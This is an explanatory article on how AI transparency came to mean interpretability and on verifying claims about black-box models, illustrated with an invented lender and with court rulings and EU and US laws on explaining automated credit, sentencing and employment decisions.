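# Interpretability in place of transparency, and the move to verifying claims about black-box AI

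## What transparency means in AI, and how it came to be read as interpretability

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making information about an AI system available to outsiders. Its oldest form is disclosure, in which an organisation states that it uses a system and describes the system's purpose, data and performance. Since about 2016, many researchers and lawmakers have used "transparency" to mean people's ability to understand how a system reaches its outputs, which is more exactly called interpretability. Disclosure and interpretability overlap, and much writing on AI policy treats them as the same, but an organisation can provide either one without the other. Other researchers study how an outsider could check whether a particular claim a company makes about its system is true.

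### The basic terms

Most of the systems at issue are machine-learning models. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure fits to past examples. In a lending model, the weights determine how it sorts good borrowers from bad ones, and nobody writes that rule down. A model is a *black box* when people can see its inputs and outputs but its workings are secret, too complex to follow, or both.

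*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand how a model turns inputs into outputs. An *explanation* is an account of why a model gave the output it did. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. For the rest, engineers use a separate method to produce an explanation afterward, called a *post hoc explanation*. A post hoc explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model computed, but it can be clear and plausible without being faithful.

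A *claim* is a statement about a model or its developer that is precise enough to be true or false. "We lend responsibly" is too vague to qualify. *Verification* means checking a claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever made it. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a paper on criteria for explainable models, defines a claim as verifiable if a method acceptable to the intended audience can determine whether the claim accurately describes the model's behaviour. The method can be mathematical derivation, experiment, logical inference or computation. The audience matters in practice because a proof that satisfies a mathematician is no use to a refused borrower unless she has reason to trust the mathematician.

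How much a checker can do depends on their access to the model. With *query access*, a checker can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With *inside access*, a checker can read the model's weights and its internal activity, which is the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output. An *audit* is an examination of a system or company against stated claims or standards, normally by an independent party.

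### A lender and its four claims

Suppose that a lender uses a trained model to decide applications for personal loans. It turns down an applicant, she complains, and the lender answers with four claims. (The lender, the applicant and the claims are all invented.)

1. The model refused this applicant because of a short credit history.
2. Approval rates for men and women differ by at most three percentage points.
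3. Changing the postcode alone never changes a decision.
4. The model that decided this application is the one that the auditor examined.

The two claims need different evidence. Claim 1 is about what caused a single decision, while Claim 2 is about totals over many decisions, which anyone with the records can calculate without knowing anything about the model. If the lender approved 640 of 1,000 men and 615 of 1,000 women, the gap is 2.5 percentage points and the claim holds for that period.

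Claim 3 covers every possible application. It can be refuted by a single pair of applications that differ only in postcode and get different outcomes, but even ten thousand pairs with matching outcomes would not prove it. Inspecting the model might settle the matter easily if the postcode is not an input. Otherwise, proving the claim requires *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a model has a stated property for every input in a defined range.

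Claim 4 has nothing to do with how the model works. A lender could show an auditor a good model in March and run a cheaper one in April, and even a full understanding of the March model wouldn't expose the swap. If the lender also wants to keep its weights secret, the check may need a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

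Verifying one claim about an AI system does not verify the others. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) points out that a lending system can be fair, robust and secure across an entire portfolio and still leave the lender unable to substantiate a particular refusal. The paper therefore measures verifiability for each decision, and it treats record-keeping as a good part of the remedy. A lender that keeps the relevant inputs, the outputs and a record of the handoffs between automated steps can later explain more of its decisions without help from the AI supplier.

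### Three sources of opacity

Outsiders may fail to understand a model for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret on purpose. The people concerned may lack the technical training to understand what they are shown. Or the mathematics of machine learning may not match the way people reason about meanings, so that even a trained reader with full access cannot follow it. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) draws on Burrell's distinction. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a June 2026 essay by the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, uses much the same division and pairs each kind of opacity with its own response.

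The first obstacle to transparency is secrecy. Suppose the lender bought its model from a vendor under a contract that forbids showing anyone the weights. Neither hiring a statistician nor using a better explanation method will help the applicant. Someone with authority has to ask whether the reason for withholding the weights is sound.

Opacity can also come from a lack of expertise. Suppose the lender has published its whole model, a scorecard that adds or subtracts points for each answer on the form. The applicant cannot make sense of it, though a debt adviser could in a few minutes. She needs someone to explain the model, which can stay as it is. Larsson and colleagues are wary of the usual policy answer, educating the public, because asking every consumer to become literate in AI can shift the work of scrutiny onto the people least able to do it.

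When the obstacle is complexity, neither publication nor an adviser is enough. The model might combine thousands of small decision rules, and even the engineers who built it could not explain in words why it refused this applicant. Cofone's answer is partial disclosure, since it is still possible to report what data went in, what the error rates are and how the developer tested the system. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel's philosophical paper about computing in science, sorts such partial knowledge into three kinds: knowledge of the algorithm, of how programmers implemented it in code, and of how the code ran on particular hardware and data. The lender may use a textbook method while a bug in the code drops a field from the form, or may run sound code on last year's records. Claim 4 is about the run, so knowing the algorithm does not help to check it.

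Interpretability research addresses the opacity that comes from complexity. It helps readers without expertise a little, when it yields explanations in ordinary language, but does nothing about secrecy. When "transparency" starts to mean interpretability, people tend to overlook the other two sources of opacity, secrecy and lack of expertise.

### How the word changed its meaning

The use of transparency as a tool of governance goes back at least to the anti-corruption debates of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when, according to Larsson and colleagues, reformers pressed companies and governments to be more open. They assumed that anyone who could see an organization's records could understand them. That assumption did not hold for machine learning, and much of the newer vocabulary dates from 2016.

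In June 2016, Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that machine-learning papers kept declaring models interpretable without defining the word. He proposed dividing interpretability into *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, and *post hoc explanation*, which concerns what else we can learn from it.

Lipton described three levels of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree reads "blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution for linear models, which add up weighted inputs, but nobody could offer such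 a guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation.

No family of models always passes or always fails these tests. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a simple model's weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has information about old age or weak immunity. Similarly, the lender's weight on length of credit history may change a good deal once the model also has the applicant's age, so reading claim 1 off a scorecard takes more care than one might expect.

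Post hoc explanations can be text, pictures, simplified models of how a system behaves near one case, or lists of similar past cases. They can be useful without showing how the system works. Lipton noted that people explain their own decisions this way, and that deciding and explaining may be separate processes. He also warned that a developer might, deliberately or not, tune a system to produce plausible but misleading explanations, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to hide discrimination.

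*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its candidate models by Lipton's three levels, and it caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Transparency in this sense is a property of the model, whereas the older sense concerns what an organisation lets outsiders know. If the lender kept a ten-line scorecard secret, it would still be transparent in Lipton's sense but opaque in the older one.

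Two months after Lipton's paper, DARPA, the US defence research agency, opened a four-year programme on the subject. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributed the problem partly to AI's success. Early AI systems reasoned by logical inference on symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could produce a trace of their steps. They were also expensive to build and brittle in real conditions. The machine-learning methods that displaced them worked better but were harder to explain. DARPA saw an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning among the most accurate and least explainable methods, and decision trees among the least accurate and most explainable.

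DARPA sketched three strategies. Researchers might modify deep networks to learn features that people can name, or train models with a structure that a person can follow. They might also treat any existing model as a black box, experiment on it, and infer a simpler approximate model from its inputs and outputs. For this last strategy, which it called model induction, DARPA even considered using "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. An operator may well want a plausible story, but the wording does not require the story to be faithful to that reasoning.

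DARPA intended its explanations for a narrow audience. Its examples are an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm flagged some activity, and an operator who tests an autonomous system before a mission. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies that the user is an expert in the subject, but not in AI. This user works alongside the system and has to decide how far to rely on it. The audience doesn't include the refused applicant, or an auditor who suspects that the lender is wrong about its own model. That is reasonable for a military research programme, but it becomes a problem when others borrow the programme's idea of explanation for public accountability.

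The idea reached a wider public in April 2016, when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many readers took to contain a right to an explanation of automated decisions. While the rules were still new, Lipton noted that nobody had settled how to prove such an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing".

Since then, many authors have defined transparency as understanding. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for rating AI systems, defines it as a user's ability to understand and predict a system's performance, intent and reasoning, and requires tests with users for the top rating. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, divides transparency into explainability and interpretability. Article 13(1) of the Act, as quoted in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), similarly requires high-risk systems to be transparent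 enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately.

But the change is far from complete. In a draft taxonomy, the US standards agency NIST (2021) defined transparency as whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability as whether people can easily understand how the system operates, and interpretability as whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. That account of transparency is closer to verification than to understanding. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another. Researchers have not settled how explainability and interpretability differ. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) treat interpretability as a passive property of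 a model and explainability as the active production of reasons, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors separate the terms while others use them interchangeably.

### Whether either can stand in for the other

Interpretability is distinct from transparency, because a developer can disclose a model without making it understandable, and can explain it without disclosing what outsiders need to know.

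Some developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, publish the weights for anyone to download, which is about the most generous form of disclosure. But there are far too many weights to read. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, had 175 billion, and Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has a trillion. The weights also do not show what data the developer trained the model on. Hohensinner and colleagues explain that training transfers knowledge from the data into the weights, but the weights do not link back to the data, so a developer can release an open model and keep its training data secret.

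The lender's model would be far smaller, but an applicant would still learn nothing about claim 1 from a file of numbers. Disclosure helps a great deal with checking, though, even where it does little for understanding. An outside group with the weights could search for a counterexample to claim 3 by running the model on pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. It could also estimate the gap in claim 2 if it had a set of representative applications. An auditor could compare the published file with the one on the lender's servers to help check claim 4.

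In the opposite case, the lender keeps its model closed but attaches an explanation tool that reports the factor that counted most in each refusal. Even if every report is faithful, the applicant knows only why the model refused her. She does not know whether the lender built the model to predict repayment or profit, whose past loans it learned from, how often it turns away people who would have repaid, or whether those mistakes fall more heavily on one group. Individual explanations cannot be combined into an error rate, because an error rate depends on what later happened to borrowers like her.

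A fully interpretable model has the same gap. One can follow a scorecard line by line without learning how well it predicts. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, and gives interpretability as a reason. That choice makes the models easier to follow for people who can see them, but it doesn't give outsiders access to them.

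### When complexity covers for secrecy

A harsher objection to reading transparency as interpretability is that it suits those who would rather disclose nothing, because their decision to keep a model secret then passes for a fact about the technology. If people attribute a model's opacity to its complexity, an explanation tool looks like the natural remedy, and the model itself can stay closed. The organisation that built the model usually picks the tool as well, so outsiders get an explanation from the party with the most to lose and cannot check it against the model.

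Cofone illustrates the point with a case from American health insurance. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusals of such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. According to a lawsuit, roughly nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials and information on how its internal AI review board works, but did not require it to publish source code.

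The reversal figure comes from one side's lawsuit, and patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so it can't be taken as the tool's overall error rate. It would still have given a regulator ample reason to start asking questions. The company could have released it at any time without revealing any code, and the program's complexity doesn't justify withholding refusal rates.

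Some secrecy is still legitimate. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers should submit to far more checking, but accepts that privacy, safety and competition sometimes rule out open publication. Larsson and colleagues describe the law in this area as balancing the public's need to supervise AI systems against the protection of security and competition.

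Developers also argue that people who know the criteria will game them. Cofone replies that this worry is sound only if applicants can easily change how they score on a criterion without improving their real standing. Payment history doesn't meet these conditions, because someone who improves it over years has become a better risk. The debt ratio does meet them, in an example from Lipton. Borrowers can improve it by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them more able to repay. So a lender might have a fair case for not disclosing how it weighs the debt ratio, but a weak one for payment history. Developers need to argue for secrecy one criterion at a time, because blanket appeals to gaming or trade secrets would justify more secrecy than is warranted.

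Disclosure can also vary by audience. Cofone suggests aggregate results for the public, detailed validation studies for regulators, and code for independent auditors under confidentiality agreements. Under this scheme, the lender would publish its approval rates by sex, which answers claim 2, and show the model only to an auditor. The applicant then relies on the auditor having seen the right model, so everything else depends on claim 4.

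### A statement of the problem from 2020

Brundage and several dozen coauthors from AI companies, universities and research institutes published their report in April 2020. It grew out of a workshop on trust in AI development, and they narrowed the subject to verifiable claims as they wrote. Many AI companies had adopted ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept to them. Brundage and colleagues wanted claims that were precise enough to be falsifiable and that people could produce evidence for. They did not require the mathematical proof that formal verification seeks. Most of the claims they had in mind could at best be shown to be likely or unlikely, and some important ones might not be verifiable at all.

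Section 3.2 of the report, on interpretability, opens with the problem that "It's difficult to verify claims about 'black-box' AI systems", meaning systems that give no reasons for their outputs and no view of what happens inside. The lack of agreement about what interpretability means adds to the difficulty. The report recommends that AI developers and funding bodies support interpretability research "with a focus on supporting risk assessment and auditing". It treats understanding a model as a way to check whether what the developer says is true. Its other nine recommendations include independent audits, logs of how a system was built and run, rewards for people who find flaws, and secure hardware.

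Brundage and colleagues did not think every model had to be interpretable, because a long record of good performance might be enough and interpretability might mean giving up too much privacy. They considered it more important where a wrong prediction harms people or where those affected need some way to act on the result, as with bank loans. They expected it to become a key part of audits in the most sensitive areas, where developers could deploy certain systems only after giving auditors an adequate understanding of how the model behaves.

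This view dates from 2020, when methods for explaining single predictions of image classifiers were among the most developed in the field. Research on the internals of language models has advanced a great deal since then, and in 2026 Brundage and other co-authors made a separate proposal about audits. The difficulty the section identifies is less dated. An explanation must give its reader enough insight, which researchers can study by asking readers, and it must be faithful to the model, which is much harder to establish because there is no known correct explanation to compare it with. People who could already reliably predict what a model would do would not need the explanation.

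For this reason the paper warned against using interpretability methods to give clear explanations where clarity is not feasible, since this could lead to "unjustified trust". If a tool gave "short credit history" as the reason for every refusal, most applicants and perhaps a busy regulator would find that sensible, and nothing in the wording would reveal that the model had relied on the postcode.

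## Why high-stakes decisions create a demand for explanations

Much of the demand for explanations comes from people who lost something after a model scored them and wanted to dispute the result. Courts in Wisconsin, Texas and Luxembourg have ruled on three such disputes, over a prison sentence, teachers' jobs and a mobile phone contract. In each case, a private company had designed the scoring method and treated it as a trade secret. The people concerned wanted to check their scores, and the courts gave them quite different answers.

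### A secret risk score in sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a tool that Northpointe designed for corrections departments. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the assessment when ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

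Loomis appealed, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), considered whether the use of COMPAS had denied him due process. In earlier cases, defendants had won the right to see the reports judges used in sentencing, so that they could correct mistakes. Loomis argued that a bar chart of scores did not let him do this, because he could not see how COMPAS weighed each factor. The court replied that he had seen everything the judge saw. The assessment listed 21 questions about his record and the answers to them, including twelve earlier arrests, and he could have pointed out any that were wrong. He could also have offered evidence that the scores were too high.

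That answer covers the inputs but not the calculation. If the software had combined 21 correct answers wrongly, neither Loomis nor the judge could have found out. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The secrecy also hindered Loomis's argument about sex. He contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it scored men and women the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Nobody in court could determine who was right. The majority decided that the dispute did not matter, because taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

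The court upheld the sentence but barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis had asked for the scoring method, but the court instead required written cautions in every report with a COMPAS assessment. These include warnings that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

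The sentencing judge had helped the state's case by saying afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. That may well be true, but it is a post hoc explanation, and nobody can test it by having the same judge decide the case again without having seen the bar charts. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but wrote separately that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, and over her dissent they had refused a brief that Northpointe offered to file. A judge who understands the tool as poorly as the justices did will struggle to decide how far to discount a score because of the cautions.

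### Teachers who could not check their scores

Starting in the 2011–12 school year, the Houston school district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. The software company SAS compared the growth of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

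The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered the evidence in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). SAS kept its software secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores it received, and it conceded that a teacher would be unable to reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than a teacher would get.

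Scores could be wrong because of data-entry mistakes or bugs in the code. Even when the district knew of a mistake, it would not promptly correct it, because SAS would have had to rerun the analysis for the whole district. The rerun would have cost money and could have changed every other teacher's score. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility". A teacher who wanted to check her own score would have needed the data behind everyone else's.

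Judge Stephen Smith relied on a 1982 appeal by two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had questioned its director, but the samples no longer existed. The appeals court held that due process required a chance to have the samples tested independently. Smith reasoned that the teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores, and that general descriptions of the method were no substitute.

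Smith called a score accurate only in the sense that SAS had followed its own method, with the right data and properly working software. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching. The constitutional test of rationality lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. So using a score may be reasonable in principle but unfair when nobody can check it. The teachers needed something closer to the lender's claim 4, that a particular model produced a particular decision, than to claim 1, about the reason for the decision. Code and data would have let them recalculate a score even if they didn't understand why it was low.

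The ruling, which came before any trial, allowed the due process claim to go ahead and dismissed the others. Smith wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets, and that the proper remedy was to overturn a policy of dismissing people based on them. The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals over these scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

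The Wisconsin and Texas rulings can be reconciled by looking at how much the scores mattered. The Wisconsin court accepted secrecy on the basis that the score had made little difference to the sentence. In Houston, the evidence showed that scores drove dismissals, and a teacher scoring −2.01 fell into a different category from one scoring −1.99. Both cases also involved government bodies. The constitutional right to due process does not bind a private lender, so the refused loan applicant has to rely on legislation.

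### A phone contract refused in Austria

The third dispute began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, invoked Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The agency claimed trade secrecy. It told her that it had given some socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her showed a very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

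In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law. The agency disclosed nothing more, and the city authority in charge of enforcement decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision too, and the Vienna court that heard her case asked an expert what the agency ought to hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also included the scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information.

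The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), whether the GDPR required all this, and whether CK had to be able to tell if the agency's account was true. The Court answered that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, in plain language, and clear enough for her to understand which of her data the agency used. The complexity of the agency's calculations does not excuse it from this duty.

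Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right, which it described in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), as enabling the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision". Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, the invented lender could tell its applicant that it would have approved her with three years of credit history instead of one. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

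The expert in Vienna had listed the information needed to check the score, but the Court ruled mainly on what CK would need to understand it. These needs conflict to some extent, because a formula that means nothing to CK is what a statistician would want to recalculate her score. The word "actually" implies that an explanation must be faithful, and the Court held that the agency must explain the difference between the favourable result it had sent her and the one behind the refusal. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, so a person in CK's position may receive a clear explanation and little information to test it with.

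The ruling on trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may not refuse all information, and the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever a business secret was at stake. An authority that holds both the secret method and the explanation could compare them, but the Court described the authority's job as balancing interests and did not say that the authority must check whether the explanation is true.

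### Rights to an explanation in European law

The GDPR right chiefly concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender might hope to avoid it by having an employee sign off each refusal, but the Court had already made that harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) on the blog SmarterArticles.

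Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's preamble. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls the right's extent disputed, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) contrasts readings that range from a limited right to be informed to a full right to explanation. Now that the Court has found "a genuine right to an explanation" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the more useful dispute is over what counts as a good enough explanation.

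Borrowers gained a further right on November 20, 2026, when new EU rules on consumer credit began to apply. According to SmarterArticles, Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive lets them ask for human intervention, a clear explanation of the credit assessment and a review of the decision. The right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee signs off on the decision.

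The EU's AI Act adds duties for both the vendor and the lender. Article 13, the transparency duty for high-risk systems, covers what the vendor tells the lender, but it does not require any of that information to reach the applicant. Article 86 gives the applicant a claim against the lender. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes it as entitling her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision. A lender could probably comply by saying that the model's score determined the outcome and that credit history and debt counted most. The wording does not clearly require the lender to explain how the model combined those factors.

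Neither article is of much use to her yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The new date is December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit assessment, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 13 follows these dates. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because it is outside the chapter on high-risk duties and its original date, August 2, 2026, has passed. But it gives rights only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so a refused borrower can safely count on it only from December 2027.

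### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s. A lender that refuses a consumer's application has 30 days to send an adverse-action notice, which must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rules, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to say so even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

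However, the lender need not say how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender may also choose how to identify the principal reasons. One accepted method selects the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another uses the average for all applicants. The choice of method can change which reasons the applicant receives, as these invented figures for a points-based scorecard show.

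| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 35 | 36 |
| Debt ratio | 30 | 42 | 60 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, she scores 25 points lower on credit history and 12 points lower on the debt ratio, so credit history ranks as the first reason for the refusal. Compared with all applicants, she scores 26 and 30 points lower, so the debt ratio ranks first. One notice could list both reasons. But the CFPB advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help, so if the scorecard had twenty factors, the choice of comparison group could determine which reasons she is told. Claim 1, that the lender refused her because of a short credit history, is therefore less definite than it sounds, even for a scorecard that anyone could read.

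The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to AI. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the trade publication DS News, it concluded that lenders must give specific reasons even if a black-box model makes those reasons difficult to identify. In the second circular (2023), the CFPB said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not fit.

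The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons, so a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone still has no lawful way to write the notice. But the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no excuse is no longer in force, and lenders might now be more tempted to use that excuse.

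Some states are adding their own rules. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes. According to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026), the state has since adopted rules that also cover those two activities.

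### Four uses of an explanation

Someone refused a loan may want an explanation to correct wrong data, get a different result next time, contest the decision, or find out whether the lender acted lawfully. Laws and courts tend to use the word "explanation" for all of these purposes, although only some of them require an account of how the model works.

A person has to see her data to correct it. If a lender's file dates an applicant's oldest account to 2024 when she opened it in 2014, she can find the mistake in a copy of the file and have it corrected without knowing anything about the model. The Court of Justice therefore placed this check under the general right to see one's personal data, apart from the right to an explanation. In the United States, the source of the data also matters. A lender must disclose that it relied on information from an outside source, and *Fed's AI Warning Puts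 Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that a borrower's rights over a rental history depend on how the lender obtained it. An explanation may help an applicant decide which of two hundred entries to check first. In Houston, seeing her own data would not have been enough for a teacher to check her score, because the score also depended on other people's data.

To get a different result next time, the applicant needs to know what would have led to approval. The lender can find this out by running altered versions of her application through the model, which requires query access but no understanding of the model's internals. An American notice is little help here, because she can't tell from "length of residence" whether hers was too long or too short. If the lender retrains its model in April, a threshold from March may also no longer apply, so a promise from the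 lender to honour that threshold would help her more.

What a refused loan applicant needs to contest the decision depends on her grounds. If she suspects a miscalculation, she needs someone to recalculate the score, as the Houston teachers did. She may instead accept the calculation but argue that her case is unusual. For example, her credit history may be short only because she recently moved from abroad. She then needs to know which factor hurt her, and she needs a person with the authority to override the model. If she thinks the lender's rule is unreasonable, she needs to know the rule, which requires an account of which factors the model uses and how they count. The account must also be faithful. If it lists her repayment record as the cause when the real cause was her postcode, she will waste her appeal proving that she pays her debts.

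Checking whether decisions are lawful usually takes evidence about many people. For example, one woman's explanation can't show the gap in approval rates between men and women, which is the subject of claim 2. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices, PYMNTS reported. A refusal notice that gives "employment record" as the reason could be accurate without revealing that the record acted as such a proxy.

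Sometimes, though, the legal question is about how the system works. In *Loomis*, the parties disagreed on whether COMPAS used sex to predict reoffending or only to choose a comparison group, and they could not settle this from a bar chart. Northpointe knew the answer and could have given it in a paragraph, without any advance in interpretability.

### Whether people are held to a lower standard

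Judges and loan officers are opaque too. Nobody can observe the reasoning that led a loan officer to refuse an application, and the reasons she gives may not be the real ones. If society accepts such decisions from people, it seems to apply a double standard when it demands more from a model.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin argued in favour of risk scores on the ground that human decisions are opaque. The majority wrote that officials throughout the criminal justice system had made decisions without any tested facts, often leaving them to "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". On this view, even a secret score could be an improvement if it is accurate. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about one case in ten and encouraged them to use their own judgment, but nobody can inspect that judgment either.

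Arguably, the law requires much the same explanations from human and automated decision-makers. Under the CFPB's commentary, lenders that use human judgment must also give reasons that relate to what the decision-maker actually reviewed. *Deep opacity and AI* argues that the GDPR's demands merely reflect people's expectation that others can justify their decisions to some extent. Article 22 of the GDPR does single out decisions made without human involvement, but the extra protection consists mostly of access to a human being and a chance to object. The Court of Justice required intelligible reasons rather than the full formula, and a careful loan officer could provide roughly the same.

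There are also good reasons to treat models differently from people. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants who come to her desk, and they can try another branch, but a faulty model makes the same mistake in every branch, and in other banks if they buy from the same vendor. Models are also easier to check than people, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about them. An auditor can change the postcode on an application and run the model again, while a loan officer asked whether she would have approved the same applicant at a different address can only guess.

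The comparison with people does not excuse secrecy. A sentencing judge in Wisconsin must state reasons on the record, and a higher court can overturn a sentence that lacks them. No judge may withhold those reasons as a trade secret. In all three cases, the obstacle was a company's decision to withhold a method it could have disclosed to a court, which has no parallel in human minds.

The argument is stronger against a demand that lenders give up every model whose calculations nobody can follow. If the alternative is a loan officer who is just as hard to understand and makes more mistakes, borrowers gain nothing from the switch. But that defence holds only if the model does make fewer mistakes, and not at the expense of one group. A lender that uses this defence has to produce error rates for the model and for the people it replaced, and let someone else check them.

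## How explanations of opaque models are produced, and what they can support

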